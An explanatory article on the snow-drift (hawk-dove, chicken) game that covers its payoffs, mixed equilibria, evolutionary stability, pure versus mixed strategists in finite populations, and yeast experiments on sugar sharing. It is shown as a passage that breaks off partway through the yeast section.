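# The Snow-Drift (Hawk-Dove) Game as a Model of Diversity Incentives and Anti-Coordination

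## What the snow-drift game rewards

In the snow-drift game, a model from game theory, two players each choose one of two actions, and each does best by choosing the action the other doesn't. Biologists usually call it the hawk-dove game, and economists and political scientists call it chicken. Researchers have used it since the 1970s to study animal fights, and more recently to study shared resources and jobs that somebody has to do. *Invasion of optimal social contracts* (Lütz, Amaral and colleagues, 2022) instead uses it to model a policy that encourages people to differ from the majority of their group.

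Each player in the snow-drift game gains by being different, but this does not imply that the group gains from having both kinds of player. In the standard version of the game, the group does not gain, as the payoffs show.

### Two drivers in a blizzard

Later writers usually trace the story to the economist Robert Sugden's 1986 book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*. Two drivers are on their way home when a blizzard traps them on either side of a snowdrift. Each can get out and shovel or stay in the warm car. If either clears the road, both get home. If neither does, both wait until spring in the version on EvoLudo, a tutorial site by the mathematical biologist Christoph Hauert.

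Getting home is worth b to each driver, and clearing the drift takes effort c, which is smaller than b. A driver who does all the work therefore still gains overall. If both drivers shovel, each puts in c/2. Game theorists call shoveling "cooperating" and staying in the car "defecting", and they label one player's four possible payoffs R, S, T and P, for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment.

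| What the two drivers do | Payoff to the driver in question | With b = 4 and c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both shovel | R = b − c/2 | 3 |
| This driver shovels, the other stays in the car | S = b − c | 2 |
| This driver stays in the car, the other shovels | T = b | 4 |
| Both stay in the car | P = 0 | 0 |

Each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does. If the other driver shovels, joining in yields b − c/2 and staying in the car yields b, so staying is better by c/2. If the other driver stays in the car, shoveling yields b − c and staying yields 0, so shoveling is better by b − c. With the numbers above, staying yields 4 rather than 3 in the first case, and shoveling yields 2 rather than 0 in the second.

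Each driver wants the other to shovel, and neither values difference for its own sake. This gives the game two lopsided Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither driver can gain by changing strategy alone. In each, one driver shovels and earns 2, while the other does not and earns 4. The driver who shovels would prefer to swap places, but would earn 0 by simply stopping.

The drivers are in a snow-drift game only if b exceeds c. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) points out that if c is greater than b but less than 2b, they are in a prisoner's dilemma instead. With b = 4 and c = 5, sharing the work still gives each driver a payoff of 1.5, but clearing the drift alone gives −1, which is worse than staying stuck. Each driver's best reply is therefore to stay in the car, whatever the other does.

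### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known model of why cooperation fails. In its simplest form, a cooperator gives up c so that the partner gains b. The payoffs are R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0, so defecting is better by exactly c whatever the partner does. Two defectors therefore get 0 each, when they could have had b − c each. Doebeli and Hauert derive the snow-drift game from this one by letting the cooperator also gain b and letting two cooperators split c between them.

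The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the others chase hares gets nothing. Each hunter's best reply is therefore to do what the others do. Everyone prefers that all hunt stag, but when all are hunting hare, no hunter has a reason to switch alone.

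Two payoff differences are enough to tell these games apart. T − R is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator. S − P is what a player gains by cooperating with a defector.

| Game | Payoffs from best to worst | T − R | S − P | Best reply | Where a large population ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | positive | negative | Defect | Everyone defects |
| Stag hunt | R, T, P, S | negative | negative | Match the partner | Everyone cooperates or everyone defects, depending on the start |
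| Snow-drift | T, R, S, P | positive | positive | Differ from the partner | A mixture |
| Harmony | R, T, S, P | negative | positive | Cooperate | Everyone cooperates |

In the harmony game, shown in the last row, cooperating is always best. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) lists it beside the other three games because it fills the one remaining combination of signs. It is dull as a puzzle but a very good result for anyone designing a reward.

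Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*, interpret the signs of the payoff differences as motives. A positive T − R represents greed, the temptation to exploit a partner who cooperates, and a negative S − P represents fear of cooperating alone. The prisoner's dilemma has both, the stag hunt has only fear, and the snow-drift game has only greed. Cooperation does not collapse among the drivers because, although they may hope to get away with doing nothing, none of them is afraid to shovel alone.

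Researchers still sort models by the signs of T − R and S − P. *Resonant Amplification of Demographic Noise in Stochastic Common-Pool Resource Dynamics* (2026) analyzes people who draw on a shared resource. In that model T − R is always positive, which rules out the stag hunt and the harmony game. The game is a snow-drift game if S − P is positive and a prisoner's dilemma if it is negative.

*Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) gives "snowdrift" and "chicken" as other names for the stag hunt, in which the best reply is to match the other player's move. The order of the payoffs is therefore a more reliable guide than the name to which game a paper describes.

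### Where the mixture comes from

So far there have been two players. Now suppose a large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, which theorists call well-mixed, and let x be the share of people who cooperate. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x. The average payoffs are then

cooperator: xR + (1 − x)S

defector: xT + (1 − x)P

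and the cooperator's advantage over the defector is

(1 − x)(S − P) − x(T − R).

At the mixed equilibrium the advantage is zero, so that nobody gains by switching. Solving for x gives the cooperating share:

x* = (S − P) / (S − P + T − R).

For the drivers, S − P is b − c and T − R is c/2, so the equilibrium share is 1 − c/(2b − c). With b = 4 and c = 2, the differences are 2 and 1, and the share is two thirds. The formula uses only these two differences, so games with quite different payoffs can have the same equilibrium. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) illustrates chicken with R = 6, S = 2, T = 7 and P = 0, which gives the same differences and therefore the same equilibrium.

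An equilibrium is only a point where the pressure to change vanishes. Whether a population would ever get there, or stay there after a knock, is a separate matter, and it needs some account of how choices spread. The usual one is replicator dynamics: a choice spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. With two choices the rule comes to

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (the cooperator's advantage),

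where dx/dt is the rate at which the cooperating share changes. The factor x(1 − x) is there because a choice needs both people who already make it and people left to convert.

Suppose 90% of the population shovels. With the drivers' payoffs, a shoveler averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, while someone who stays in the car averages 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, because the other driver nearly always shovels. The share of shovelers therefore falls at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.7, or about 0.06. If only 30% shovel, a shoveler averages 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.3 and a sitter averages 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, because most sitters meet other sitters and go nowhere. The share of shovelers then rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.1, or about 0.23. From either starting point, it moves toward two thirds, where both choices earn 8/3.

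This works because the cooperator's advantage shrinks as cooperators become common. The advantage is close to S − P, which is positive, when cooperators are very rare, and close to R − T, which is negative, when nearly everyone cooperates. Somewhere in between it crosses zero, and after any drift from that point, the choice that has become too rare earns the higher payoff. *Well-mixed populations* (Hauert, 2004) states that the mixture is stable exactly when S exceeds P and T exceeds R, which is also when neither uniform population is stable.

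The stag hunt also has a mixed equilibrium, which the same formula finds. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* uses a stag hunt with R = 10, S = 0 and T = P = 8, so a hare is worth 8 no matter what anyone else does. Both differences are negative, −2 and −8, and x* is 0.8. But here the advantage of hunting stag rises as more people hunt stag. When 79% do, a stag hunter averages 7.9 and would do better hunting hare. At 81% the average is 8.1, so hare hunters start switching to stag. A population at exactly 80% would stay there, but any small change would eventually lead everyone to hunt stag or everyone to hunt hare. Lütz and colleagues treat this kind of point as an invasion barrier, the share of a population that must adopt a new norm before it spreads by itself.

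In the prisoner's dilemma, the two differences have opposite signs, so the formula's result is either undefined or outside the range from zero to one, and the game has no mixed equilibrium.

Replicator dynamics is a strong assumption. It follows naturally if payoffs are offspring. For people who learn or imitate, the review *Evolutionary games on graphs* warns that other rules may fit better, and that the smooth description can fail when people interact only with particular neighbors. The direction of the pressure is more robust than the exact path, because it requires only that people in a well-mixed population tend to move toward the strategy with the higher current payoff.

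### The same game with a fight in it

In the hawk-dove game, two animals want the same resource, which is worth V. A Hawk fights for it. A Dove displays and retreats if the other animal attacks. When two Doves meet, each gets V/2 on average. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets 0. When two Hawks meet, they fight, and each has an even chance of winning V or suffering an injury that lowers its payoff by C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. The model assumes that C is larger than V, which makes this average negative.

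If playing Dove counts as cooperating, then R = V/2, S = 0, T = V and P = (V − C)/2, and the order from best to worst is again T, R, S, P. The hawk-dove and snow-drift games share more than this order, because adding the same amount to every payoff, or dividing them all by the same positive number, changes no comparison between them. For example, when V = 2 and C = 6, the hawk-dove payoffs are R = 1, S = 0, T = 2 and P = −2. Adding 2 to each gives 3, 2, 4 and 0, which are the drivers' payoffs when b = 4 and c = 2.

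The same thing can be done in general. Shift and stretch the payoffs until P = 0 and R = 1. Both games then take the form

T = 1 + k and S = 1 − k,

where k is c/(2b − c) for the drivers and V/C for the animals. Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013), in *If Cooperation is Likely Punish Mildly*, scaled the payoffs in this way for experiments with students, and used k (which they write as r) to set how costly it was to cooperate. The cooperating share at equilibrium is 1 − k and the defecting share is k. Expensive shoveling means more people in their cars, and a resource that is valuable relative to the injury means more Hawks. Biologists add that the mixture is an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that does better than any rare alternative once it is common.

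The Snowdrift, Hawk-Dove and Chicken games are the same game told through different stories. In Chicken, two people drive at each other or toward a cliff, as in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, and the one who swerves loses face. EvoLudo favors the snowdrift story because the other two have no obvious place for cooperation. Lütz and colleagues chose it because they wanted to describe a group in which people feel free to hold an unusual view, and a contest between a Hawk and a Dove suggests an antagonism they did not mean.

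The preference is reasonable, but the friendlier story still involves a conflict of interest. The driver who stays in the warm car benefits from the other driver's shoveling, just as the Hawk benefits from the Dove's retreat.

### When a mixture is good for the group

Each player in the snow-drift game gains by differing from the partner. The pair as a whole gains by differing only if the combined payoff of a cooperator and a defector, T + S, exceeds the 2R that two cooperators earn.

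For the drivers, T + S and 2R both equal 2b − c, because the road gets cleared once and both people get home whoever does the shoveling. In the hawk-dove game, both sums equal V. So in the standard form of either game, a pair that chooses different strategies produces the same total as a pair that cooperates, but divides it less evenly.

A population that mixes at random does worse than that, because some pairs will consist of two defectors. In the scaled game every meeting yields an average of 1 per player unless both defect, in which case it yields 0. At equilibrium a share k of the population defects, two defectors meet with probability k², and the average payoff is

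1 − k².

For b = 4 and c = 2, k is one third, and the mixture gives each driver an average of 8/3, one ninth less than the 3 each would get under full cooperation. When k is 0.9, the average falls to 19% of the full-cooperation payoff. All of the loss comes from meetings in which each driver waits for the other to get out.

In every game with the snow-drift ranking, the average payoff at equilibrium is less than R, whatever the value of T + S. This is because cooperators and defectors earn the same average payoff at equilibrium, and a cooperator gets R from some partners but only S, which is smaller, from the rest. Doebeli and Hauert therefore class the game as a social dilemma, like the prisoner's dilemma, even though some cooperation survives in it.

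In some versions of the game, a mixture would be good for the group. Suppose that b = 6 and c = 4, but that two people shoveling at once get in each other's way, so that R drops from 4 to 3. Now T + S is 8 and 2R is only 6. Two drivers who met this drift every week and took turns would average 4 each, more than the 3 they would get by shoveling together. Even strangers who mix at random could do better than full cooperation, averaging 3.2 if 80% of them shoveled. But the equilibrium share of shovelers is only 2/(2 + 3), or 40%, which gives an average of 2.4. Peña and Nöldeke show that the stable mixture in a snow-drift game always contains less cooperation than the level that would maximize the average payoff, whether or not that level is full cooperation.

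Some authors exclude this possibility at the outset. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* requires that 2R exceed T + S, so that mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. This is a sensible condition for calling a strategy "cooperation", but the two drivers' payoffs, defined by b and c, do not satisfy it because 2R exactly equals T + S.

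Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, a chapter in a later edition of the 1986 book, describes a similar game with a different order of payoffs. Two drivers approach a crossroads, and each can slow down or keep going. If one slows, both get through, with a slight delay for that driver. If both slow, they still have to settle who goes first, which Sugden takes to be worse for both of them than if only one had slowed. If neither slows, the result is worst of all. Each driver still does best by doing the opposite of the other, which makes this an anti-coordination game. But S, the payoff for slowing alone, is larger than R, the payoff when both slow, whereas in the snow-drift game R is larger. At the mixed equilibrium of either game, each driver's expected payoff is a weighted average of R and S. That average is below R in the snow-drift game but above it here, so these drivers do better at the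 mixed equilibrium than if everybody slowed down.

At the crossroads, each driver would still rather be the one who keeps going, but in pure anti-coordination neither player prefers one role over the other. For example, two friends might each promise to bring either bread or cheese to a picnic. Bread with cheese is worth 1 to both, two loaves or two cheeses are worth 0, and neither friend cares who brings which. Here T = S = 1 and R = P = 0. In the mixed equilibrium, half of people bring bread and half bring cheese. The average payoff is then one half, and no other split does better when people choose at random, so individual incentives lead to the mixture that is also best for the group.

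Lütz and colleagues used snow-drift payoffs to reward diversity. Under these payoffs, two people who choose differently earn unequal amounts, and two who both choose one option earn more than two who both choose the other. A flat bonus for differing from one's partner would create a different incentive, because it would pay both people the same amount whenever they differed.

The picnic still goes wrong half the time if the friends choose at random. They lack symmetry breaking, which means a role, label or coin toss that settles who does what. A rule such as "whoever lives nearer the bakery brings the bread" would double their payoff, and neither would have reason to object. The two drivers could also use a rule, such as "whoever is heading downhill shovels". Each would follow it once the other did, since 2 is better than 0, but the downhill driver would have preferred the opposite rule.

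## Hawks and doves: how a stable mixture arises

In many species of snake, rival males wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash antlers furiously but don't attack when an opponent turns away and exposes its unprotected side. The Arabian oryx has such long, backward-pointing horns that two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to fight. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) begins with these cases because they seem puzzling. The winner of a fight gains mates or territory and leaves more offspring, so males would be expected to evolve to fight as dangerously as they can.

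The accepted explanation for restrained fighting was that a species whose members kept injuring each other would die out. John Maynard Smith and George Price thought this relied too heavily on group selection, the idea that traits spread because they help the group, which they considered effective only in rather special circumstances. A snake that used its fangs would win its fights and father more young, even if that harmed the species. A review in the London Review of Books, *Evolution and Theory of Games*, describes how restrained fighting became a paradox once biologists thought of selection as acting on individuals, since restraint then had to benefit the animal that showed it.

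### The 1973 simulation

Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests on a computer. Two animals take turns, and each turn they can use a harmless tactic, use a dangerous one or retreat. A dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then has to retreat. An animal gains 60 points for winning, loses 100 for a serious injury and scores zero for retreating unhurt. It also gets small penalties for scratches and small bonuses for finishing quickly.

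Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies and ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen pairings. Hawk always uses the dangerous tactic. Mouse never uses it, and flees as soon as its opponent attacks. Bully attacks, but backs down if the opponent keeps hitting back. Retaliator fights harmlessly unless its opponent attacks, and then hits back. Prober-Retaliator does the same, but occasionally tries an attack in case its opponent doesn't hit back.

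A population of Hawks is unstable because Hawks average −19.5 against each other, while a Mouse among them averages 19.5 by running away unhurt. Retaliators average 29 against each other, and a Hawk among them averages −18.1. So restraint benefits the individual, provided that others hit back and that an animal which retreats will get another chance to mate. Changing either condition enough reverses the result. If a single dangerous move caused injury 90% of the time, the advantage would go to whoever struck first, and Hawk would be stable. Hawk would also be the best strategy for an animal that fights only once in its life, since for that animal retreating is as bad as injury.

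The simulated population ends up mostly as Retaliators or Prober-Retaliators, which isn't a mixture of fighters and non-fighters. But the payoffs between Hawks and Mice form a snow-drift game. A Hawk gets 80 against a Mouse, two Mice get 29 each, a Mouse gets 19.5 against a Hawk, and two Hawks get −19.5 each. With Mouse as the cooperator, these are T, R, S and P in descending order. If these were the only two strategies, the formula for the mixed equilibrium would give 43% Mice and 57% Hawks, with both averaging about 24. A Bully entering this population would average about 37, so the mixture would not survive. Stability is always relative to a particular set of strategies, and the game below has only two.

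Since the best reply to a Hawk is to retreat, an animal also gains if others take it for a Hawk. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that this is why some threat displays look like maniacal rage, and why other animals should sometimes test whether the display is a bluff. Adult male elephants may have a signal they can't fake. During musth, a periodic state, a dark fluid runs down the elephant's face and other elephants keep away. The fluid breaks the symmetry between the animals by determining which one retreats.

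### Why 40% are hawks

The hawk-dove game keeps only Hawk and Dove, with the payoffs given earlier: V for the resource, C for the injury, and C larger than V. Let h be the share of hawks in a well-mixed population. The average payoffs are

hawk: h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V

dove: (1 − h)V/2

and the hawk's advantage over the dove is

(V − Ch)/2.

This is zero when h = V/C. Below that share hawks earn more and spread, and above it doves do.

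If V = 4 and C = 10, two hawks that meet get −3 each, a hawk that meets a dove gets 4 while the dove gets 0, and two doves get 2 each. The population settles at 40% hawks, where hawks and doves both average 1.2 per encounter.

In a population of doves, everyone would earn 2. Animals in the stable mixture earn 0.8 less on average because 16% of meetings are between two hawks, and each hawk loses an average of 5 from fighting in those meetings. The doves can't keep earning 2, because the first hawk to appear among them earns 4.

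More dangerous weapons would make this population better off. If C rises from 10 to 20, the hawk share falls to 20% and the average payoff rises to 1.6, because fights become rarer faster than they become worse. This is an answer to the original puzzle, but it depends on both hawks running the same risk. In the 1973 simulation, where the first animal to strike could disable the other, a large enough increase in danger had the opposite effect.

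### What "evolutionarily stable" means

Maynard Smith and Price's exact definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) has two parts. Write E(p, q) for the payoff of strategy p against strategy q. Then p is an ESS if, for every alternative q, either

E(p, p) > E(q, p),

or E(p, p) = E(q, p) and E(p, q) > E(q, q).

The second line deals with ties. If a mutant does as well against residents as they do against each other, it can become more common by chance until mutants start meeting each other. The residents then have to do better against mutants than mutants do against each other. Retaliator, which the paper calls an ESS, narrowly fails this part of the definition. Mice and Retaliators never attack each other, so every pairing of the two strategies yields 29 and Mice can become more common by chance.

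In the hawk-dove game, let a strategy be a probability of playing hawk, with p* = V/C. Against an opponent who plays hawk with probability p*, hawk and dove earn the same, so every strategy does. The first condition therefore always ends in a tie, and everything depends on the second. Against an opponent who plays hawk with probability q, each unit of hawk probability adds (V − Cq)/2 to the payoff. The equilibrium strategy plays hawk with p* − q more probability than q does, so

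E(p*, q) − E(q, q) = (p* − q)(V − Cq)/2 = (C/2)(V/C − q)².

The square is positive unless q = V/C, so p* earns more against any other q than q earns against itself. With V = 4 and C = 10, an animal that plays hawk 40% of the time averages 2.8 against doves, who get 2 against each other, and −1.2 against hawks, who get −3 against each other.

The protection is weak against a rare mutant. If a share e of the population plays q and the rest play p*, the residents' advantage is e times the expression above. If the mutants are pure hawks and make up 1% of the population, their expected payoff is 0.018 lower than the residents'. That difference eventually removes them from a very large population, but chance can easily outweigh it in a small one.

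### An objection to the mixed state

*State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games* (Sun and Guo, 2026) proposes testing whether a predicted strategy remains a best response when the population differs slightly from what an analyst reports. The hawk-dove mixture fails this test. If the analyst reports that 40% of a population are hawks but the true share is slightly different, playing hawk 40% of the time is no longer a best response.

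Playing hawk 40% of the time is no longer the best choice if the share of hawks differs from 40%, however slightly. At 41% hawks, a hawk earns 1.13 and a dove 1.18, so an animal that plays hawk 40% of the time earns 1.16 and would do better as a pure dove. At 39% it would do better as a pure hawk. Sun and Guo therefore conclude that the hawk-dove game, like two-strategy anti-coordination games generally, has no "state-robust" equilibrium. In a coordination game, where matching is best, each uniform population is state-robust because a small error in the shares doesn't change which choice is best.

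Sun and Guo state explicitly that this doesn't contradict evolutionary stability. In a population that plays hawk 41% of the time, the residents average 1.1595 and the equilibrium strategy earns 1.16. The ESS definition requires the equilibrium strategy to beat the residents, but not every other strategy, and pure dove earns even more. As doves spread, the hawk share falls back toward 40%, so the payoff gap that makes the mixture fail their test also restores it after a disturbance.

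The objection matters more to an organizer who has to tell people what to do. If the organizer uses an imperfect estimate and asks everyone to play hawk with probability 0.4, following that instruction will nearly always be slightly worse than the best available choice. The loss is small here, 0.02 at 41% hawks, but nobody in the mixture has a positive reason to follow the instruction exactly.

### Two ways to get 40% hawks

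"40% hawks" could describe two kinds of population. In what biologists call a monomorphic population, every animal plays hawk in 40% of its contests. In a polymorphic one, 40% of the animals always play hawk and the other 60% always play dove. Chalub and Souza (2025) note in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* that any blend of the two also fits the description.

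Maynard Smith and Price had already encountered this in 1973, in a second model where neither animal can hurt the other and whoever holds out longer wins. The stable outcome is a spread of limits on how long animals will hold out, with short limits common and long ones rare. No single limit is stable, because a mutant that holds out slightly longer would win every time. They concluded that either the animals differ genetically or each one varies its behavior from contest to contest.

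Replicator dynamics doesn't distinguish a 40:60 mixture of hawks and doves from a population of randomizers who each play hawk with probability 0.4. A random opponent from either population plays hawk with probability 0.4, so every strategy earns 1.2 on average against it. Adding randomizers to the mixture doesn't change the overall rate of hawk play, so everyone's expected payoff stays the same.

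Hauert reaches the same equilibrium starting from a population in which every player randomizes. If the population cooperates less often than the equilibrium rate, a mutant that cooperates slightly more can invade, and if it cooperates more often, a mutant that cooperates slightly less can invade. The average probability of cooperating therefore moves to the share that the formula gives for fixed types. This average alone does not determine whether the population consists of fixed types or randomizers.

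### What chance does to the tie

Real populations are finite, so chance changes their mix of strategies even when every strategy earns the same payoff. Theorists had argued that this would favor randomizers, and that a large enough population would almost certainly end up consisting only of them. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, found that selection distinguishes between the two kinds of population in subtle ways. In their hawk-dove simulations, randomizers were more likely to take over than pure strategists, but this was far from certain however large the population was.

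Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, explain this mathematically. Their model has a fixed number K of animals of three types: pure hawks, pure doves, and randomizers who play the equilibrium strategy. Two animals meet at random and one replaces the other. The first animal wins with probability

1/2 + (its average payoff − the other's)/(4C),

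so the one with the higher payoff has only a modest edge. They set C = 2V, which puts the equilibrium at 50% hawk play.

The population quickly reaches a state where half of all play is hawk. Many combinations of the three types satisfy that condition, and all three types earn the same payoff in any of them. Chance repeatedly moves the share of hawk play slightly away from half, and selection brings it back. Whenever the share is not half, the randomizers earn more than the population average, by the same squared expression used to prove stability. Each departure and return therefore tends to leave slightly more randomizers.

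A larger population has smaller accidents, which weakens this push. But it also weakens the random drift that the push has to overcome, and by the same proportion. That is why population size drops out of the result. If y is the share of pure doves when the population first reaches balance, the chance that randomizers eventually take over is

1 − G(y)/G(1/2), where G(y) = 1 − (1 + y)e^(−y).

Starting from equal thirds, the formula gives the randomizers a probability of about 0.51 of taking over the population. Chance alone would give them one third, so they have an advantage, but in almost half of cases they die out and leave a population of fixed types. Simulations with 2,000 animals matched the formula.

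The contest is much more lopsided when one side starts out rare. A single randomizer in a population of hawks and doves takes over with probability about 1.7/K, or roughly one in 1,200 when K is 2,000. For one hawk and one dove among 1,998 randomizers, the formula gives about a one in 700,000 chance of taking over. If these three types were the only ones and mutations kept reintroducing them, randomizers would dominate the population most of the time.

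When Nunn and colleagues allow any probability of playing hawk, the outcome depends on which side of V/C each type's probability falls. Two types on the same side compete until one disappears, which takes a time proportional to K, while two types on opposite sides sustain each other for a time that grows exponentially with K. In one run with 2,000 animals, the three types played hawk 10%, 30% and 90% of the time. The 30% type was closest to the equilibrium, but it died out and the other two remained.

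How the population evolves depends on which types are already present. If every type plays hawk less often than the equilibrium rate and mutants differ only slightly from their parents, selection toward the equilibrium is stronger in larger populations, and all types end up very close to it. If a group of pure hawks is already established, their number adjusts to keep the overall rate at V/C, so the other animals face little pressure to play hawk at any particular rate. A mutant closer to the equilibrium still has an advantage, but this advantage no longer grows with population size, and the other types can drift far from the equilibrium by chance. Lasting differences between animals can therefore arise in the model even though randomizers have the advantage.

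### Mutation and very small populations

These results assume that mutations are rare enough for the population to settle between them. Tarnita, Antal and Nowak (2009), in *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with mixed strategies*, study what happens when mutations are more frequent. In their model, an offspring usually inherits its parent's probability of playing hawk but sometimes gets a new one, drawn at random between 0 and 1. They assume weak selection, meaning the game has only a small effect on reproduction, and calculate each strategy's average frequency over time.

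The equilibrium strategy is always more common than average, but it is usually not the most common. With m for the population size times the mutation rate, the most common strategy plays hawk with probability

(V/C)(1 + m/2) − m/4,

or at the nearest end of the range if this falls below 0 or above 1. For V = 2 and C = 5, which again puts the equilibrium at 40%, and m = 1, the result is 35%. Once m reaches 8, it is pure dove. Newcomers who pick a strategy at random play hawk half the time on average, which is more than 40%, so a population full of them is a good place to be a dove. When V/C is above one half, mutation favors hawks instead, and at exactly one half it makes no difference.

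The differences in this model are slight. In the 40% example with ten animals, every strategy's frequency is within about 2% of the average. Tarnita and colleagues also calculate only long-run averages, which can't show whether the animals alive at one time resemble each other. Their result is a reason for caution in inferring the equilibrium from the most common behavior, but it doesn't establish which kind of population to expect.

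The mixture can break down in very small populations. With one hawk and one dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets nothing, so the hawk's descendants take over no matter how large C is. Chalub and Souza consider a case with V = 3 and C = 10, where the equilibrium is 30% hawks. In populations of up to about 13, a lone hawk has a better chance of taking over than it would by luck alone, because it meets only doves while every dove has to face a hawk.

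### Which kind of diversity

The difference between the two readings is crucial for someone who wants a diverse group. If four of ten animals are always hawks, the group has four hawks every day. If each of the ten instead plays hawk with probability 0.4, the group has four hawks on average, but none on about one day in 165. More importantly, the randomizers are all the same. Their behavior varies, but none of them is consistently a hawk from one day to the next.

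That may be enough if the aim is only to spread people across two roads or two tasks. But Lütz and colleagues had in mind something closer to a group in which some people hold an unusual view long enough to develop it and argue for it. Only a population of fixed types provides that, and snow-drift payoffs alone don't guarantee one. The payoffs determine how often each choice occurs, but whether anyone sticks to a choice depends on the starting population, the available strategies and luck.

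## Yeast that share sugar, and the effect of neighbors

Baker's yeast cells with a working copy of the gene *SUC2* make invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose (table sugar) into glucose and fructose. The splitting happens just outside the cell membrane, so cells that make no invertase can eat the products too. Biologists call the producers cooperators and the non-producers cheats. Each cell's type is fixed, and biologists can mix the two types in any proportion and count them again a few days later, which is hard to do with snakes or deer.

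### The 2009 experiment

Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden ran the best-known version of this experiment at MIT and published it in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast* (2009). They found that about 99% of the glucose and fructose diffuses away before the cell that made it can take it in. They then grew producers in well-mixed liquid with a strain that lacked *SUC2*.

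A few non-producers placed among producers became more common. A few producers placed among non-producers also became more common over a wide range of conditions. Each strain did better when it was rare, and the cultures settled into a mixture. Gore says of the result in MIT News' *The games microbes play* that "it doesn't matter where you start."

The team lowered the producers' share at equilibrium in two ways. One was to supply less histidine, an amino acid that the non-producers could make but the producers could not. This slowed the producers' growth and in effect increased the disadvantage of cooperating. The other was to add glucose, which made invertase less useful.

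### Why one percent is enough

The puzzle is how a producer that loses 99% of its sugar survives at all. Gore and colleagues' model starts by counting sugar. Let x be the share of producers, and let ε be the fraction of its own sugar that a producer keeps, about 0.01. Measured in units of what one producer makes, the sugar available to each cell is

producer: ε + (1 − ε)x

non-producer: (1 − ε)x.

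Suppose first that growth rises in proportion to sugar, and that making invertase costs c. The producer's advantage is ε − c, whatever the value of x. If c is larger than ε, non-producers always win and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is smaller, producers always win and the game is a harmony game. No mixture is stable, because neither type gains an advantage from being rare. *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (Hauert, 2006) reaches the same conclusion for groups of any size, provided each additional cooperator adds the same benefit.

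Real yeast gains a lot from the first traces of sugar and much less from further helpings. Gore and colleagues represented this by raising the amount of sugar to a power of about 0.15. The producer's advantage becomes

[ε + (1 − ε)x]^0.15 − [(1 − ε)x]^0.15 − c.

With ε at 0.01, the benefits before subtracting the cost are:

| Share of producers | Non-producer's benefit | Producer's benefit | Difference |
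|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| 2% | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.035 |
| 10% | 0.707 | 0.717 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0.900 | 0.903 | 0.003 |
| Nearly all | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.002 |

A lone producer keeps only 1% of its sugar, but that 1% gives it half the benefit of living in a culture full of producers. Once producers are common, the same 1% adds almost nothing. The mixture settles where the benefit of keeping that 1% equals the cost of production, c. This happens at about 10% producers if c is 0.01, and at about 4% if c is 0.02.

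Added glucose has the same effect as sugar from other producers. If the medium already holds 5% of the glucose that a culture of only producers would make, the equilibrium share of producers at c = 0.01 falls from about 10% to about 5%. If it holds a little over 10%, producers disappear. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* models the whole metabolism of the same yeast and also describes three possible outcomes: producers win, non-producers win, or both persist, depending on the cost of invertase and the fraction of sugar that producers keep.

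With c = 0.01, the extreme cases give R = 0.99, T = 0.998, S = 0.49 and P = 0, which is the snow-drift order. But the mixed-equilibrium formula then gives 98% producers instead of 10%, because it assumes that payoffs change linearly with the mixture, and here they curve sharply. The order of the payoffs is enough to predict a mixture, but the four values give a very poor estimate of its proportions.

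The curved model's predicted proportions are also unreliable, because they depend heavily on the cost. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, measured that cost by growing both strains on scarce glucose with no sucrose, so that producers gained nothing from making invertase. Non-producers had a 4% advantage. Putting c = 0.04 into the model gives an equilibrium below 2% producers, while the laboratory mixtures described below settled at between 9% and 46%. Strains and growing conditions differed, so this mismatch doesn't refute the model, but its explanation of why the strains coexist is more trustworthy than the percentages it predicts.

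Ordinary yeast also varies its behavior, making much less invertase when glucose is plentiful. In *Games microbes play*, a 2010 conference abstract, Gore points out that this is the optimal strategy for a snow-drift game, since such a cell cooperates only when its competitors are cheats. So although each cell either has the invertase gene or lacks it, those that have it adjust their production to the cells around them.

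### A mixture that outgrows the producers

With the two drivers' payoffs, a population does best when everybody shovels. MacLean and colleagues found an exception in yeast. They spread invertase producers and non-producers in various proportions on agar plates containing 2% sucrose, waited until the sugar ran out and counted the cells. Invertase clearly helped growth. Pure producers grew at 0.56 doublings an hour, while pure non-producers, which can absorb some sucrose whole, grew at 0.46. But the highest final cell counts came from plates that had started with both strains.

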